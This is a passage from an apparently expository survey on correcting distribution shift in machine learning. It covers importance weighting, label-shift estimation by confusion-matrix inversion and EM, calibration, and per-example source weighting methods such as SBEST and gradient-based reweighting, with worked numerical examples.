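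If the model does not contain the truth, unweighted maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong parameters. The same paper proves that, in this case, the excess target risk of weighted likelihood over the best parameters in the model is at most of order 1/m, up to a logarithm, provided the weights are bounded. Its proof that this rate is optimal covers only specially constructed cases, so the theory is much less complete for misspecified models. The learner also rarely knows whether the model is misspecified. One informal check is to fit the model with and without weights. A difference much larger than sampling error suggests that the model is too simple or that the weights are wrong.

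A result similar to the well-specified one holds for much more flexible models. Kernel ridge regression fits a curve by minimising the average squared error plus κ times a measure of the curve's roughness. In *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022) prove that the unweighted method, with a well-chosen κ, achieves the best possible rate up to a logarithmic factor. They assume that the true curve belongs to the kernel's function class and that no importance weight exceeds M. The learner needs to know M but not the individual weights.

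The best κ is usually smaller with the shift than without it, because the penalty flattens the curve most where source data are sparse, and the target may have many inputs there. In Ma and colleagues' bound, the best κ for a typical kernel is proportional to M^(−1/3), up to a logarithmic factor, where M is the largest weight. A largest weight of 8 thus halves κ. Tuning κ on source data would therefore smooth the curve too much.

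The form of the penalty also matters. Without a shift, minimising squared error over all curves no rougher than the true one works as well as ridge regression. Ma and colleagues construct cases of covariate shift in which this constrained fit is strictly worse. They say this is because it finds the closest curve as measured on source inputs, which can be very far from the closest one on target inputs. When the weights have no upper limit but a finite second moment, they show that ridge regression with suitably clipped weights reaches the optimal rate. *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2023) extends the analysis of both types of shift to other losses, including those used for classification.

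### Networks that fit every training example

Large neural networks can often classify every training example correctly, and weighting may then have little effect on the final classifier. Byrd and Lipton, in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), trained networks of several types with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after enough training, most weight ratios gave results indistinguishable from those of unweighted training. An L2 penalty, which keeps the parameters small, restored part of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not.

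The log loss helps to explain this. Let z be the margin of a training example, meaning the score in favour of its correct label. Once z is large, the log loss is close to e^(−z), so a weight of w gives

w·e^(−z) = e^(−(z − log w)).

Multiplying the loss by w is therefore the same as subtracting log w from the margin. For w = 256, log w is about 5.5, which matters when the margins are around 5 but not when they are around 500. On data that the network can separate, training keeps increasing the margins, so the weights gradually lose their influence. An L2 penalty stops the margins from growing, so the weights keep some of their influence. If the loss instead fell like 1/z², where z is the margin, multiplying it by w would be the same as dividing the margin by √w, and that effect would not disappear as the margins grew.

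Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give a formal account along these lines, based on the kind of solution that gradient descent tends towards. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) points out that real training stops after a finite number of steps, so the weights can still matter through their effect on the margins. Early stopping can therefore preserve the correction, but the strength of the correction then depends on when training stops, which has nothing to do with how far the target differs from the source. Byrd and Lipton noticed the same problem with the L2 penalty.

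A network that fits every training example can still be wrong between the source examples, especially where they are sparse, so it is not necessarily well specified. When the weights' effect fades, weighting has therefore stopped working as a correction, but the network may still need one.

Recent experiments don't settle how much weighting matters under covariate shift. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small study, found, as earlier work had, that weights affected image classifiers mainly early in training and worked better with regularisation. Its three covariate-shift experiments showed little difference in test accuracy, but its authors suspect that their data were unsuitable for testing this.

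*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) addresses the variance problem by computing the weights from learned features instead of the raw inputs. If the features contain everything about x that helps to predict y, a classifier built on them needs correction only for shifts in the features. Suppose twenty independent inputs each shift by half a standard deviation, but the label depends on only one. Weighting by all twenty gives the weights a second moment of 148, so 10,000 source examples count as about 70. Weighting by the relevant one gives 1.28, so they count as about 7,800. But the learner has to identify that input correctly, because ignoring a shift that affects the labels brings back the bias the weights were meant to remove.

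## How is label shift corrected?

Under covariate shift, the importance weight is a function of the input, and it becomes hard to estimate when the input has many features. Label shift is easier. The inputs within each class have the same distribution in source and target, so they cancel from the ratio:

w(x, y) = P_T(x, y)/P_S(x, y) = P(x|y)P_T(y) / [P(x|y)P_S(y)] = P_T(y)/P_S(y).

Each class therefore has a single weight, no matter how many features the input has. The source must contain every class that occurs in the target, to avoid dividing by zero. In the bell-curve example, positives make up 90% of the source and 50% of the target, so the weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 for positives and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for negatives.

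Pooling doesn't change the distribution of inputs within each class, so a learner with some target labels can weight the whole pooled sample in the same way. With 100 target and 900 source examples, 86% of the pool is positive, and the weights become 0.58 for positives and 3.57 for negatives.

### Weighting the loss or adjusting the predictions

A learner who knows the weights can multiply each training loss by the weight of the example's class, which makes the expected training loss equal to the target risk. Alternatively, it can train without weights and correct the predicted probabilities afterwards. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive the correction from Bayes' rule:

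P_T(y|x) = w(y)P_S(y|x) / Σ w(y′)P_S(y′|x),

where the sum runs over the classes. With two classes, this multiplies the odds of + by w(+)/w(−), which is 1/9 in the bell-curve example. The source odds at x are 9e^(2x), so the adjusted odds are e^(2x), and the boundary moves from −1.10 to 0. Weighted training with unlimited data also puts the boundary at 0, provided H contains that classifier. Either way, the target error falls from 0.279 to 0.159.

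The two methods can produce different classifiers when H is restricted. Suppose a diagnostic rule may use only one of two tests. Test A detects 70% of sick patients and never gives a false alarm, while test B detects every sick patient but is also positive for 40% of healthy ones. As before, 90% of source patients and half of target patients are sick. On the source, test B errs on 4% of patients and the best rule based on test A (call everyone sick) errs on 10%, so the unweighted learner picks test B. Adjusting the probabilities afterwards can change the diagnosis for a given test B result, but it can't switch the rule to test A. Target patients who test positive on B have a 71% chance of being sick, so the adjusted rule still calls them sick and errs on 20% of target patients. Weighted training picks test A and errs on 15%.

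With finite data, adjusting a classifier's probabilities after training has some advantages over weighting the loss. Training uses every example at full weight, whereas uneven weights reduce the effective sample size. One trained model can serve any number of targets. The adjustment also works for networks that fit every training example, where weights in the loss may lose their effect. However, it needs accurate probabilities, which a classifier can lack even when its decision boundary is good.

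### Counting target labels

The simplest way to estimate the target class rates is to count the target labels. If the true share of positives is 0.5, the standard error of this estimate is √(0.25/n), or 0.11 for n = 20 and 0.05 for n = 100. In the bell-curve example, an estimate that is off by 0.11 moves the boundary by about 0.22 and raises the target error only from 0.159 to 0.165. If the learner knows the two bell curves, the target error rises on average by roughly 0.12/n, which is 0.6 percentage points for 20 labels and 0.1 for 100. Naive pooling raises it by almost 9 points here, so 20 labels are enough to remove most of this bias, even though they are far too few to train most classifiers.

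Counting works less well for rare classes, because a small sample may contain no examples of a class, which makes its estimated weight zero. If a class makes up 1% of the target, this happens in 82% of samples of 20 labels and 37% of samples of 100.

### Inverting a confusion matrix

A learner can also estimate the target class rates from unlabelled target inputs. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia classifier trained on X-rays from patients of whom 0.1% had the disease. Some months later it flags 5% of patients. Under label shift, the learner can work out the new disease rate from this 5% and how often the classifier makes each kind of mistake.

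Take any fixed classifier f. Since the inputs within a class are distributed the same in source and target, f labels the same share of each class as + in both. The share of target inputs that f assigns to class i is therefore

Σⱼ P_S(f(x) = i, y = j) w(j).

The probabilities in this sum form the confusion matrix of f, which the learner estimates from held-out source data. With k classes there are k equations and k unknown weights.

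In the bell-curve example, a threshold at 0 is right about 84% of the time in each class. With 90% positives in the source, 0.9 × 0.841 = 0.757 of source examples are positives that f labels +, and 0.1 × 0.159 = 0.016 are negatives that f labels +. In the target, f labels half of the inputs +. The equations are

0.757w(+) + 0.016w(−) = 0.5

0.143w(+) + 0.084w(−) = 0.5,

and their solution is w(+) = 0.556 and w(−) = 5, found without a single target label. The idea is old. As Lipton and colleagues acknowledge, epidemiologists published a forerunner of the estimator in 1966, in work on comparing screening tests.

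For two classes, the equations reduce to a formula that also shows when the method fails. Let r be the share of target inputs that f labels +, and let r₊ and r₋ be the shares it labels + among positives and among negatives. Then

target positive rate = (r − r₋)/(r₊ − r₋).

Any error in r grows by a factor of 1/(r₊ − r₋) in the estimated positive rate. For the threshold at 0, the denominator is 0.68, and 1,000 unlabelled inputs give a standard error of 0.023. If f is nearly uninformative, labelling 52% of positives and 48% of negatives as +, the denominator is 0.04 and the standard error rises to 0.40. If this f labelled 53% of the 1,000 inputs as +, the estimated positive rate would be 1.25 and the weight for negatives would be −2.5. If f always predicts +, the denominator is 0 and theulabelled inputs can't determine the positive rate.

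With more classes, the smallest singular value σ of the confusion matrix takes the place of the denominator. It measures how little the predictions can change when the weights change. Lipton and colleagues prove that, up to a constant, the squared error of the weights is at most

(1/σ²)(‖w‖² log(m)/m + k log(n_U)/n_U),

where n_U is the number of unlabelled target inputs. For a perfect classifier, σ is the rate of the rarest source class, so even then a rare class makes the bound worse. The learner can estimate σ from source data and use it to choose f. Lipton and colleagues set any negative weights to zero and give up the correction if σ falls below a chosen cutoff.

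The bound is conservative. It requires m to exceed 80 log(m)/σ², and in the bell-curve example σ is about 0.08, so m would have to be roughly 150,000. Yet with 900 source examples, errors in the estimated matrix add a standard error of only about 0.03 to the estimated positive rate, mostly because just 90 of those examples are negative.

### Shrinking uncertain weights

Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, avoid both the minimum sample size and the direct inversion. They estimate how far the weights are from 1, the value they would have without a shift, by minimising

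‖C(w − 1) − Δ‖ + κ‖w − 1‖.

Here C is the estimated confusion matrix, Δ is the change from source to target in how often f predicts each class, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the solution from becoming very large when C is nearly singular.

A second step moves the weights part of the way from 1 to the estimate, by a fraction ρ. In the bell-curve example, ρ = ½ gives weights of 0.78 and 3. These correspond to a positive rate of 0.7, halfway between source and target, and to a target error of 0.180. The bound on excess risk in the paper contains the terms

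(1 − ρ)‖w − 1‖ + ρ × (estimation error of the weights),

so it is lowest at either ρ = 0 or ρ = 1, depending on which quantity is smaller. A learner should ignore the weights if their likely error exceeds the shift itself.

In practice, partial weights can also help. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues trained on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection, with five of the ten classes reduced to 1% each. Training without weights worked best when there were very few unlabelled target images. Partial weights worked best with between about 10 and 500 images, and full weights with more than 1,000. With a better f, full weights became worthwhile with fewer target images. Their method usually beat plain inversion, but in some cases the unweighted classifier beat both.

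### Maximum likelihood

A confusion matrix records only which class f predicts, so it treats a probability of 51% in the same way as one of 99%. The method of Saerens and colleagues uses the probabilities themselves. It looks for the class rates that make the observed target inputs most likely, and finds them with expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps:

1. Adjust the predicted probabilities of every target input, using the current estimate of the class rates.
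2. Average the adjusted probabilities over the target inputs to get the next estimate.

In the toy spam filter, 26% of the new user's messages contain the word "free", and the source spam probabilities are 0.8 for messages with the word and 0.2 for those without it. Averaging these probabilities over the new user's messages gives 0.26 × 0.8 + 0.74 × 0.2 = 35.6%, which is the spam rate under covariate shift. Adjusting the probabilities to that rate and averaging again gives 26.9%. Repeating these two steps gives 21.7%, then 18.5%, and the estimates converge to 10%, the correct rate under label shift.

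Saerens and colleagues warned that EM might stop at a local maximum that isn't the global one. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, prove that the log-likelihood is concave, so any local maximum is global. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes a variant that updates the class rates one example at a time, starting from the rates in a subset that the classifier probably labels correctly.

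One of the 2002 experiments trained a neural network on balanced classes and tested it on sets with 10% positives. On average, EM estimated the positive rate at 14.7%, and the confusion matrix method estimated it at 18.1%. Adjusting the predictions raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6% with EM and to 93.1% with the confusion matrix, compared with 94.0% using the true rates. EM's better estimate therefore made little difference to accuracy.

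### Calibration

EM assumes that the model's probabilities are calibrated on the source, so that 70% of the inputs given a 70% chance of being positive are positive. Modern neural networks are often miscalibrated. Suppose the spam filter is overconfident and gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. EM then converges to a spam rate of 20% instead of the true 10%, however many messages arrive. After the adjustment, a message with the word has a spam probability of 69%, so the filter flags it and misclassifies 20% of the mail, when it could have misclassified 10%. The matrix method still finds the right rate, because it measures the filter's mistakes on labelled source data.

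A learner can recalibrate the model on held-out source examples. Temperature scaling divides all the model's class scores by one constant before converting them to probabilities. Alexandari and colleagues found that this left systematic errors in the average probability of each class, and added a separate constant for each class to remove them. The table shows the median squared error they measured in the weights, in thousandths, for strong shifts in CIFAR-10 with 2,000 held-out source images and 2,000 target images.

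| Calibration | EM | Confusion matrix of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5 | 3.1 |
| Temperature scaling | 9.4 | 3.1 |
| Temperature scaling with class constants | 0.4 | 2.9 |

Without calibration, EM usually did worse than the matrix methods, but with the class constants it usually did better. One exception was the mildest shifts in CIFAR-100 with 10,000 images, where the regularised matrix method had a somewhat lower error. On retinal photographs, where the share of healthy eyes fell from 73% to 50%, EM raised accuracy by 2.0 points without calibration and by 4.7 points with calibration on 1,000 images.

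*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) explains why maximum likelihood with calibrated probabilities is more accurate than the confusion matrix method. Both methods choose weights that make the classifier's outputs on the reweighted source match those on the target, but they differ in how much of the output they use. To separate the effect of this difference from that of maximum likelihood itself, the researchers gave maximum likelihood only the predicted class, along with the class probabilities that the confusion matrix implies for it. Its error rose to about that of the matrix method. With the full calibrated probabilities, the squared error could be 2 to 10 times lower, depending on the size of the shift. The paper also proves that if the probabilities are calibrated and the confusion matrix is invertible, the maximum likelihood estimate converges to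 the true weights as the target sample grows.

One of their test populations has the same two bell curves as the running example. For a target positive rate of 0.5 and an exactly known source distribution, the methods compare as follows.

| Information about each target example | Standard error with 1,000 examples | Examples needed to match 100 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Its label | 0.016 | 100 |
| Its calibrated probability | 0.021 | about 180 |
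| Its side of a threshold at 0 | 0.023 | about 215 |
| Its side of a threshold at −1.10 | 0.030 | about 370 |
| The output of the 52%/48% classifier | 0.40 | 62,500 |

Thresholding at −1.10 gives the source's Bayes classifier, which a learner would normally have. It labels 54% of negatives as positive, so its predictions give less information about the class rates than those of a classifier trained on balanced data. Keeping the predicted probabilities instead of reducing them to labels recovers the lost information. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) adds theoretical support for the robustness that maximum likelihood has shown in experiments.

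### What each kind of data contributes

Classifying well under label shift requires knowing how features are distributed within each class and how common each class is in the target. Source labels help only with the first. Maity, Sun and Banerjee (2020), in *Minimax optimal approaches to the label shift problem*, show how these two parts of the problem limit the lowest worst-case excess risk that any method can achieve for two classes.

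Their rates depend on the number of features and the smoothness of the class densities. Take four features, densities that change at a limited rate, and a target in which few inputs have a probability near one half (the share within ε of one half is at most of order ε). Ignoring constants, the excess risk is then of the order of the larger of

(n + m)^(−1/3) and 1/n

if the n target examples have labels, and the larger of

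m^(−1/3) and 1/n_U

if the learner has only n_U unlabelled target inputs. In each case, the first term is the cost of learning the class densities and the second is the cost of estimating the class rates.

With n = 100 and no source data, the first term is 0.22. Adding 10,000 source examples lowers it to 0.05, and it takes about a million to lower it to 0.01, the size of the second term. A source label is as useful as a target label for learning the class densities, whereas in the mean-estimation problem an observation from the biased source is less useful than one from the target. Unlabelled target inputs can replace target labels in the second term but don't reduce the first.

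The learner reaches these rates only if it combines the source and target data correctly. Maity and colleagues simulated a source with 50% positives and a target with 90%. One method estimated the class densities from both samples and the class rates from the target labels alone. With n fixed, its excess risk fell as m grew. Another method averaged the predictions of a source model and a target model, using a mixing weight chosen by cross-validation. Its excess risk stayed roughly constant, because averaging in the source model reduced the variance but also brought in the source's class rate, which was wrong for the target.

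Target labels and unlabelled inputs can also be used together to estimate the class rates, though the labels may add little. In the bell-curve example, adding 100 labels to 1,000 unlabelled inputs lowers the standard error from 0.021 to 0.020. The labels are more useful for checking the label-shift assumption, because counting them gives a correct estimate of the class rates under any kind of shift.

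### When the inputs within a class change too

Suppose half of the target is positive, as before, but the positives are milder cases centred at 0.5 instead of 1. With its threshold at 0, the classifier labels only 43% of target inputs +, and the matrix equations give a positive rate of 39%. Adjusting to that rate moves the boundary to 0.22, but the best boundary is −0.25.

| Boundary | Target error |
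|---|---|
| −1.10 (source classifier, no correction) | 0.297 |
| 0.22 (class rate from the matrix method) | 0.251 |
| 0 (correct class rate) | 0.234 |
| −0.25 (best for the target) | 0.227 |

The correction is still much better than none, but it overshoots, and more unlabelled inputs won't fix that. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues bound the excess risk under such violations. With full weights, their bound grows by four times the average of |1 − P_S(x|y)/P_T(x|y)| over target examples. In this example, that adds 0.79, far more than the actual excess risk of 0.024, so the bound is uninformative unless the change within classes is very small.

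Saerens and colleagues use a likelihood-ratio test to check whether the class rates have changed, and Lipton and colleagues check this by comparing the classifier's predictions on source and target. Both tests help a learner avoid an unnecessary correction. But because they assume that nothing other than the class rates has changed, a significant result is not evidence for label shift.

Lipton and colleagues suggest testing the label shift assumption by reweighting the source inputs with the estimated weights and checking whether they match the target inputs on a large set of features. If the assumption holds, the remaining difference should be no larger than sampling error. In the example with milder cases, the average of x² is 2 in both source classes, so it would stay at 2 under any label shift. In the target it is 1.63, which with 1,000 target inputs is more than five standard errors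 away, so the test detects the violation.

Passing this test doesn't establish label shift. The toy spam filter has one yes-or-no feature, and label shift can explain any word frequency between 20% and 80%, so target data in that range would pass even if the true cause were covariate shift. With target labels, the learner can check more directly by comparing target positives with source positives, and target negatives with source negatives. In the example with milder cases, 100 target labels include about 50 positives, whose average input differs from that of the source positives by 3.5 standard errors. With 20 labels, the difference is only about 1.6 standard errors, so a learner could easily miss it.

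### Weaker assumptions

Some methods allow the inputs within a class to change, but only through a few features. Symptoms may depend on living conditions as well as on the disease, for example, so a target with different living conditions would violate label shift. Sparse joint shift, which *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) discusses, lets the joint distribution of the label and some features z change, while the remaining features keep the same distribution given y and z. The same cancellation as before gives the weight

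w = P_T(y, z)/P_S(y, z).

With two classes and five age groups as z, there are ten weights to estimate instead of two, so 100 target labels give an average of ten examples per weight. The paper's own model mainly covers changes in P(y|z), such as a disease becoming more common in one age group than in another.

The learner may not know which features belong in z. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) proves that, if a single smallest set of features accounts for the shift, that set is also the smallest for which these weights turn the source distribution exactly into the target distribution. The result concerns the full distributions, and estimating them from a few target labels is much harder.

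*Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies a broader family of shifts, in which the weight is a product h(x)g(y). This reduces to label shift when h is 1 everywhere and to covariate shift when g is 1 everywhere. When both factors vary, the shift is equivalent to a label shift and a covariate shift in sequence. However, unlabelled inputs can't always determine the two factors, as in the toy spam example.

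## Can each source example get its own weight?

Under posterior drift, some source labels are right for the target and others are wrong, but a single source weight u scales both equally. In principle, importance weights that depend on both the input and the label can correct the shift. At location A in the earlier example, + has a joint density of 0.3 in the target and 0.1 in the source, while − has 0.1 in the target and 0.4 in the source. Weighting source positives by 3 and source negatives by 0.25 therefore restores the target's proportions. But computing these weights requires P_T(y|x), which the learner is trying to estimate. Practical methods instead use the few target labels to judge roughly which source examples to trust.

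### Dropping examples that disagree

One way to weight source examples individually is to train a preliminary classifier on the target sample and drop the source examples whose labels contradict its predictions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Transfer Learning* (2019) describes an early heuristic that ranks the source examples by these predictions, then gives the top k misclassified examples a weight of zero and the rest a weight of one.

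Suppose 100 of 1,000 source examples have the wrong label, and the preliminary classifier is right 80% of the time on both kinds of example. It disagrees with 80 of the wrong labels and 180 of the right ones. Dropping all 260 lowers the share of wrong labels from 10% to 2.7%. However, every remaining source label matches the preliminary classifier's prediction, so the source can't correct any of that classifier's mistakes unless the learner keeps some of the examples where they disagree.

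### Boosting

Boosting makes the judgement gradually. It trains a sequence of simple classifiers and combines their votes. After each round, the standard AdaBoost algorithm raises the weights of misclassified examples so that the next classifier concentrates on them. TrAdaBoost, from *Boosting for Transfer Learning* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2007), does the same for target examples but lowers the weights of misclassified source examples. It does so because source examples that conflict with the target data should not transfer, according to *Weighted Multisource Tradaboost* (2019). If each mistake multiplied the weight by 0.8, for example, a source example would keep 11% of its weight after ten mistakes.

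Under this rule, before rescaling, target weights never fall and source weights never rise, so the source's total share u can never grow, even if most of the source is good. *Adaptive Boosting for Transfer Learning Using Dynamic Updates* (Al-Stouhi and Reddy) addresses some weaknesses of TrAdaBoost by adding a dynamic factor to its updates. In *Transfer Learning via Minimizing the Performance Gap Between Domains*, Wang, Mendez and colleagues (2019) start from the idea that if two domains are similar, a model trained on either should do well on the other. Their algorithm, gapBoost, outperformed earlier boosting methods on their benchmarks.

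### The BEST objective

Awasthi and colleagues turn their bound on target risk into a training objective called BEST, for best-effort adaptation. The learner chooses the classifier h and a weight qᵢ for each of the n + m examples together, by minimising

Σ qᵢ(ℓᵢ(h) + dᵢ) + dis(q, p⁰) + κ∞·max(q)·‖h‖² + κ₁‖q − p⁰‖₁ + κ₂Σqᵢ².

Here ℓᵢ(h) is the loss on example i, p⁰ assigns weight 1/n to each target example and 0 to each source example, and the κ's are settings the learner tunes.

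- The weighted loss, Σqᵢℓᵢ(h), favours examples that h fits well.
- The charge dᵢ is the estimated discrepancy for a source example and zero for a target example. With total source weight u, these charges add up to u times the discrepancy.
- The term dis(q, p⁰) is the largest amount by which any classifier's loss under the weights q exceeds its average loss on the target sample.
- The κ∞ term penalises complex classifiers, and does so more strongly when the largest weight is large.
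- The κ₁ term pulls the weights towards p⁰, which is target-only training.
- The κ₂ term penalises concentrated weights, which lower the effective sample size.

A simpler version, SBEST, leaves out dis(q, p⁰). This term is at most ‖q − p⁰‖₁, so a larger κ₁ can replace it. If the weights sum to one and no target example gets more than 1/n, ‖q − p⁰‖₁ equals 2u. The discrepancy penalty and the penalty for moving q away from p⁰ then depend only on the source's total weight, so only the loss distinguishes good source examples from bad ones.

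For a fixed h, and without the κ∞ term, a source example's weight falls linearly as its loss rises, until it reaches zero. Suppose there are 100 target examples and 1,000 source examples, 100 of which are mislabeled, and that h has a loss of 0.9 on the mislabeled examples and 0.1 on all the others. If the discrepancy plus 2κ₁ equals 0.1, the best weights depend on κ₂ as follows.

| κ₂ | Examples with positive weight |
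|---|---|
| Up to 5 | Target only |
| Between 5 and 405 | Target and correctly labelled source |
| Above 405 | All examples, including the wrong labels |

At κ₂ = 55, each correctly labelled source example counts half as much as a target example, and the effective sample size is about 930. A poor choice of κ₂ would give either too little weight to the correctly labelled source examples or too much to the mislabelled ones.

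### Why the search can get stuck

With a convex loss, the objective is convex in h for fixed weights and convex in the weights for fixed h, so the learner can alternate between the two. It starts with equal weights, trains h, finds the best weights for that h, retrains h, and repeats until the objective hardly changes. If each step is solved exactly, the objective never rises. But the objective multiplies weights by losses, so it is not convex in both together, and the search can stop at a point that is not the global minimum.

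Suppose all ten target messages are spam, and the source has 60 spam and 90 legitimate messages. The learner ignores the content and gives every message the same score g between −1 and 1, with loss (1 − yg)/2 and y = +1 for spam. The discrepancy is 0.6, κ₂ is 10 and the other κ's are zero. Under equal weights, 90 of the 160 messages are legitimate, so the learner sets g = −1. Each target message then has a loss of 1, while each legitimate source message has zero loss and adds only the discrepancy of 0.6. The next step therefore puts all the weight on the 90 legitimate messages, and g stays at −1. The search ends with an objective of 0.71 and every target message misclassified. A search that starts from target-only weights sets g = 1 and ends with an objective of 0.58, with weights of 0.04 on each target message and 0.01 on each source spam message.

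Awasthi and colleagues also write the objective as a difference of two convex functions. A standard algorithm for this form always converges to a critical point, which may not be the global minimum either. Finding the global minimum requires an extra search, such as branch and bound. The two methods performed equally well in their simulation, and they used alternating steps in their other experiments with SBEST.

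### What SBEST achieved

The simulation had 20 features, a linear target rule and 1,000 source examples. Between 5% and 20% of these were noise, all copies of a single input labelled +. The labels of the rest followed a rule almost identical to the target's. With few target examples, the noise hurt both source-only training and the learner with a single source weight. As n or the noise level grew, the single-weight learner reduced the weight of the whole source, including its good examples. SBEST put most of its source weight on the good examples, and at 10% noise its accuracy hardly depended on n. The other methods that used target data became about as accurate once n was large enough. Repeated copies of one input are an unusual kind of noise, and wrong labels scattered among ordinary inputs could be harder to detect.

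The second set of experiments fine-tuned pretrained networks. In the image task, the target was four CIFAR-10 classes (frogs, horses, ships and trucks) and the source was the other six. The text task was to recognise toxic comments in the Civil Comments dataset. The target was comments with the identity label "asian", and the source was the remaining 394,000 comments. The table gives average scores over five random splits.

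| Task | Target only | gapBoost | SBEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, last layer | 88.61 | 87.1 | 89.62 |
| CIFAR-10, full model | 90.18 | 90.8 | 92.30 |
| Civil Comments, last layer | 63.1 | 64.7 | 65.8 |
| Civil Comments, full model | 65.8 | 67.2 | 68.3 |

SBEST improved on target-only training by 1.0 to 2.7 points. It also beat gapBoost, which Awasthi and colleagues re-implemented and tuned themselves, on every task. But the table has no column for naive pooling or a single tuned source weight, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from weighting examples individually.

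Target labels weren't scarce in these tasks either. The text task had 10,000 target comments for training and another 2,000 for choosing the κ's and the baselines' settings. If the score is accuracy, a score near 68% measured on 2,000 labels has a standard error of about one point. With 20 validation labels, the standard error would be about ten points, too large to choose between settings whose scores differ by two or three points.

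### Weights from gradients

SBEST judges a source example by how well the current classifier fits it. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, instead ask whether training on the example would lower the loss on a small clean set, which plays the role of the target sample. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on training example i, and g_T the gradient of the average loss on the clean set. A small step that gives example i a weight εᵢ lowers the clean loss by an amount proportional to εᵢ(gᵢ·g_T). The method therefore sets

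weight of i ∝ max(0, gᵢ·g_T),

rescales the weights in each batch to sum to one, and repeats the calculation at every step. Training takes about three times as long as usual.

For a linear classifier with log loss, gᵢ·g_T is the average over clean examples j of

sᵢsⱼ·yᵢyⱼ·(xᵢ·xⱼ),

where s is one minus the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A training example gains weight if it resembles clean examples with the same label, and loses weight if it resembles clean examples with the opposite label.

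Ren and colleagues ran two tests of this on CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise, with different networks in each. One test spread the wrong labels over all the other classes and gave the learner 1,000 clean images. The other set all the wrong labels to a single class and gave the learner 100 clean images.

| Method | Accuracy, errors spread over classes | Accuracy, errors in one class |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 46.6% | 15.9% |
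| Noisy images, unweighted | 68.0% | 59.5% |
| Noisy images, then fine-tuning on clean ones | 78.7% | 82.8% |
| Random weights | 86.1% | 69.5% |
| Gradient weights | 86.9% | 86.7% |

Random weights did almost as well as gradient weights in the first test, so most of the gain didn't come from identifying which labels were wrong. In the second test, gradient weights did far better than random ones, but early stopping before fine-tuning reached 85.2%. In both tests the true class remained the most common label for each kind of image, so the noise didn't change the Bayes classifier. The results therefore show the weights can stop a network from memorising errors, which is easier than correcting a source that usually gives the wrong label.

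Gradient weighting worked well with few clean labels. When all the errors were in one class, cutting the clean set to 15 images lowered accuracy by about two points, and using more than 100 did not improve it further. Fine-tuning on the clean images matched this accuracy at around 1,000 images.

These weights can stop working late in training, because every term in the formula above contains sⱼ, which approaches zero as the model fits the clean examples. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhang, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in very wide networks, the weights of wrongly labelled examples fall to zero and stay there while the network fits the clean set. Once the clean loss is small, approximation errors can outweigh the signal, and these examples may regain weight. In an experiment with two classes of handwritten digits, their weights slowly drifted up from zero late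 in training. The proof assumes that the network's gradients are similar within a class and dissimilar between classes.

### Judging examples by the trained model

An example's effect on a single training step may be a poor guide to its effect on the finished model. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) measure the effect over much longer stretches of training. They start with equal weights, train on the weighted source examples, and calculate how the target loss would change if each weight changed slightly. They then adjust the weights to lower the target loss, set any negative weights to zero, and repeat. To save computation, they usually split training into 10 or 20 segments and update the weights after each. Shortening the segments almost to single steps, as in the earlier method, made the results much worse.

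They also study a linear model that compares this approach with pretraining on the source and then fine-tuning on the target. Inputs have two strong features and a very large number of weak ones, and the target label equals the first strong feature. Half of the source labels are correct. The others are off by δ, upwards or downwards according to the sign of the second strong feature. Least squares on the source therefore gives the second feature a false coefficient of about 0.4δ, however large m is. Fine-tuning doesn't remove it, because with more features than target examples, the learner can fit the target labels exactly by adjusting the weak features too. With v for the total variance of the weak features, the excess risk that remains is at least

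0.16δ²(v/(v + n))²,

or 0.04δ² when n = v.

Suppose the learner could fit a model to every source subset of a fixed size, smaller than half the source, and keep the fit with the lowest loss on the target sample. At least one such subset almost certainly contains only correct labels. For n ≥ 4, Driss and colleagues prove that the expected risk of the selected fit is at most 4(n − 1)/(n − 3) times that of a fit on correct labels alone. This factor is 12 at n = 4 and about 4 at n = 100. The risk of the correct-label fit goes to zero as m grows, so the risk of the selected fit does too.

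The model's assumptions make the comparison hard for fine-tuning, because the selector has noise-free target labels and can do an exhaustive search that no real learner could. When source and target are identical, selection has no advantage in this model.

The experiments trained reward models, which predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The source was 155,577 comparisons by users of Arena, a site for comparing chatbots. The target sample was 6,796 comparisons on science, mathematics and coding, labeled by qualified annotators or automatic checks. Learned weights lowered the test loss from 0.663 to 0.557 (random guessing would score 0.693). In a separate comparison with three methods that keep only the most useful source examples, learned weights reached a loss of 0.578 and the best of the three reached 0.619.

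Another experiment combined 45,000 human comparisons with 110,000 labelled by a language model, whose labels agreed with human ones 68% of the time. Training on the mixture without learned weights gave worse results than training on the human comparisons alone, but adding learned weights gave better results than training on either source alone.

Driss and colleagues also tested how best to use a limited number of target labels. At every budget they tried, using 250 target comparisons to guide the weights and adding the rest to the training data gave a lower test loss than adding them all. This is good evidence for holding back some target labels to guide the weights, but it doesn't directly test the linear model's prediction about fine-tuning.

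### When the weights overfit

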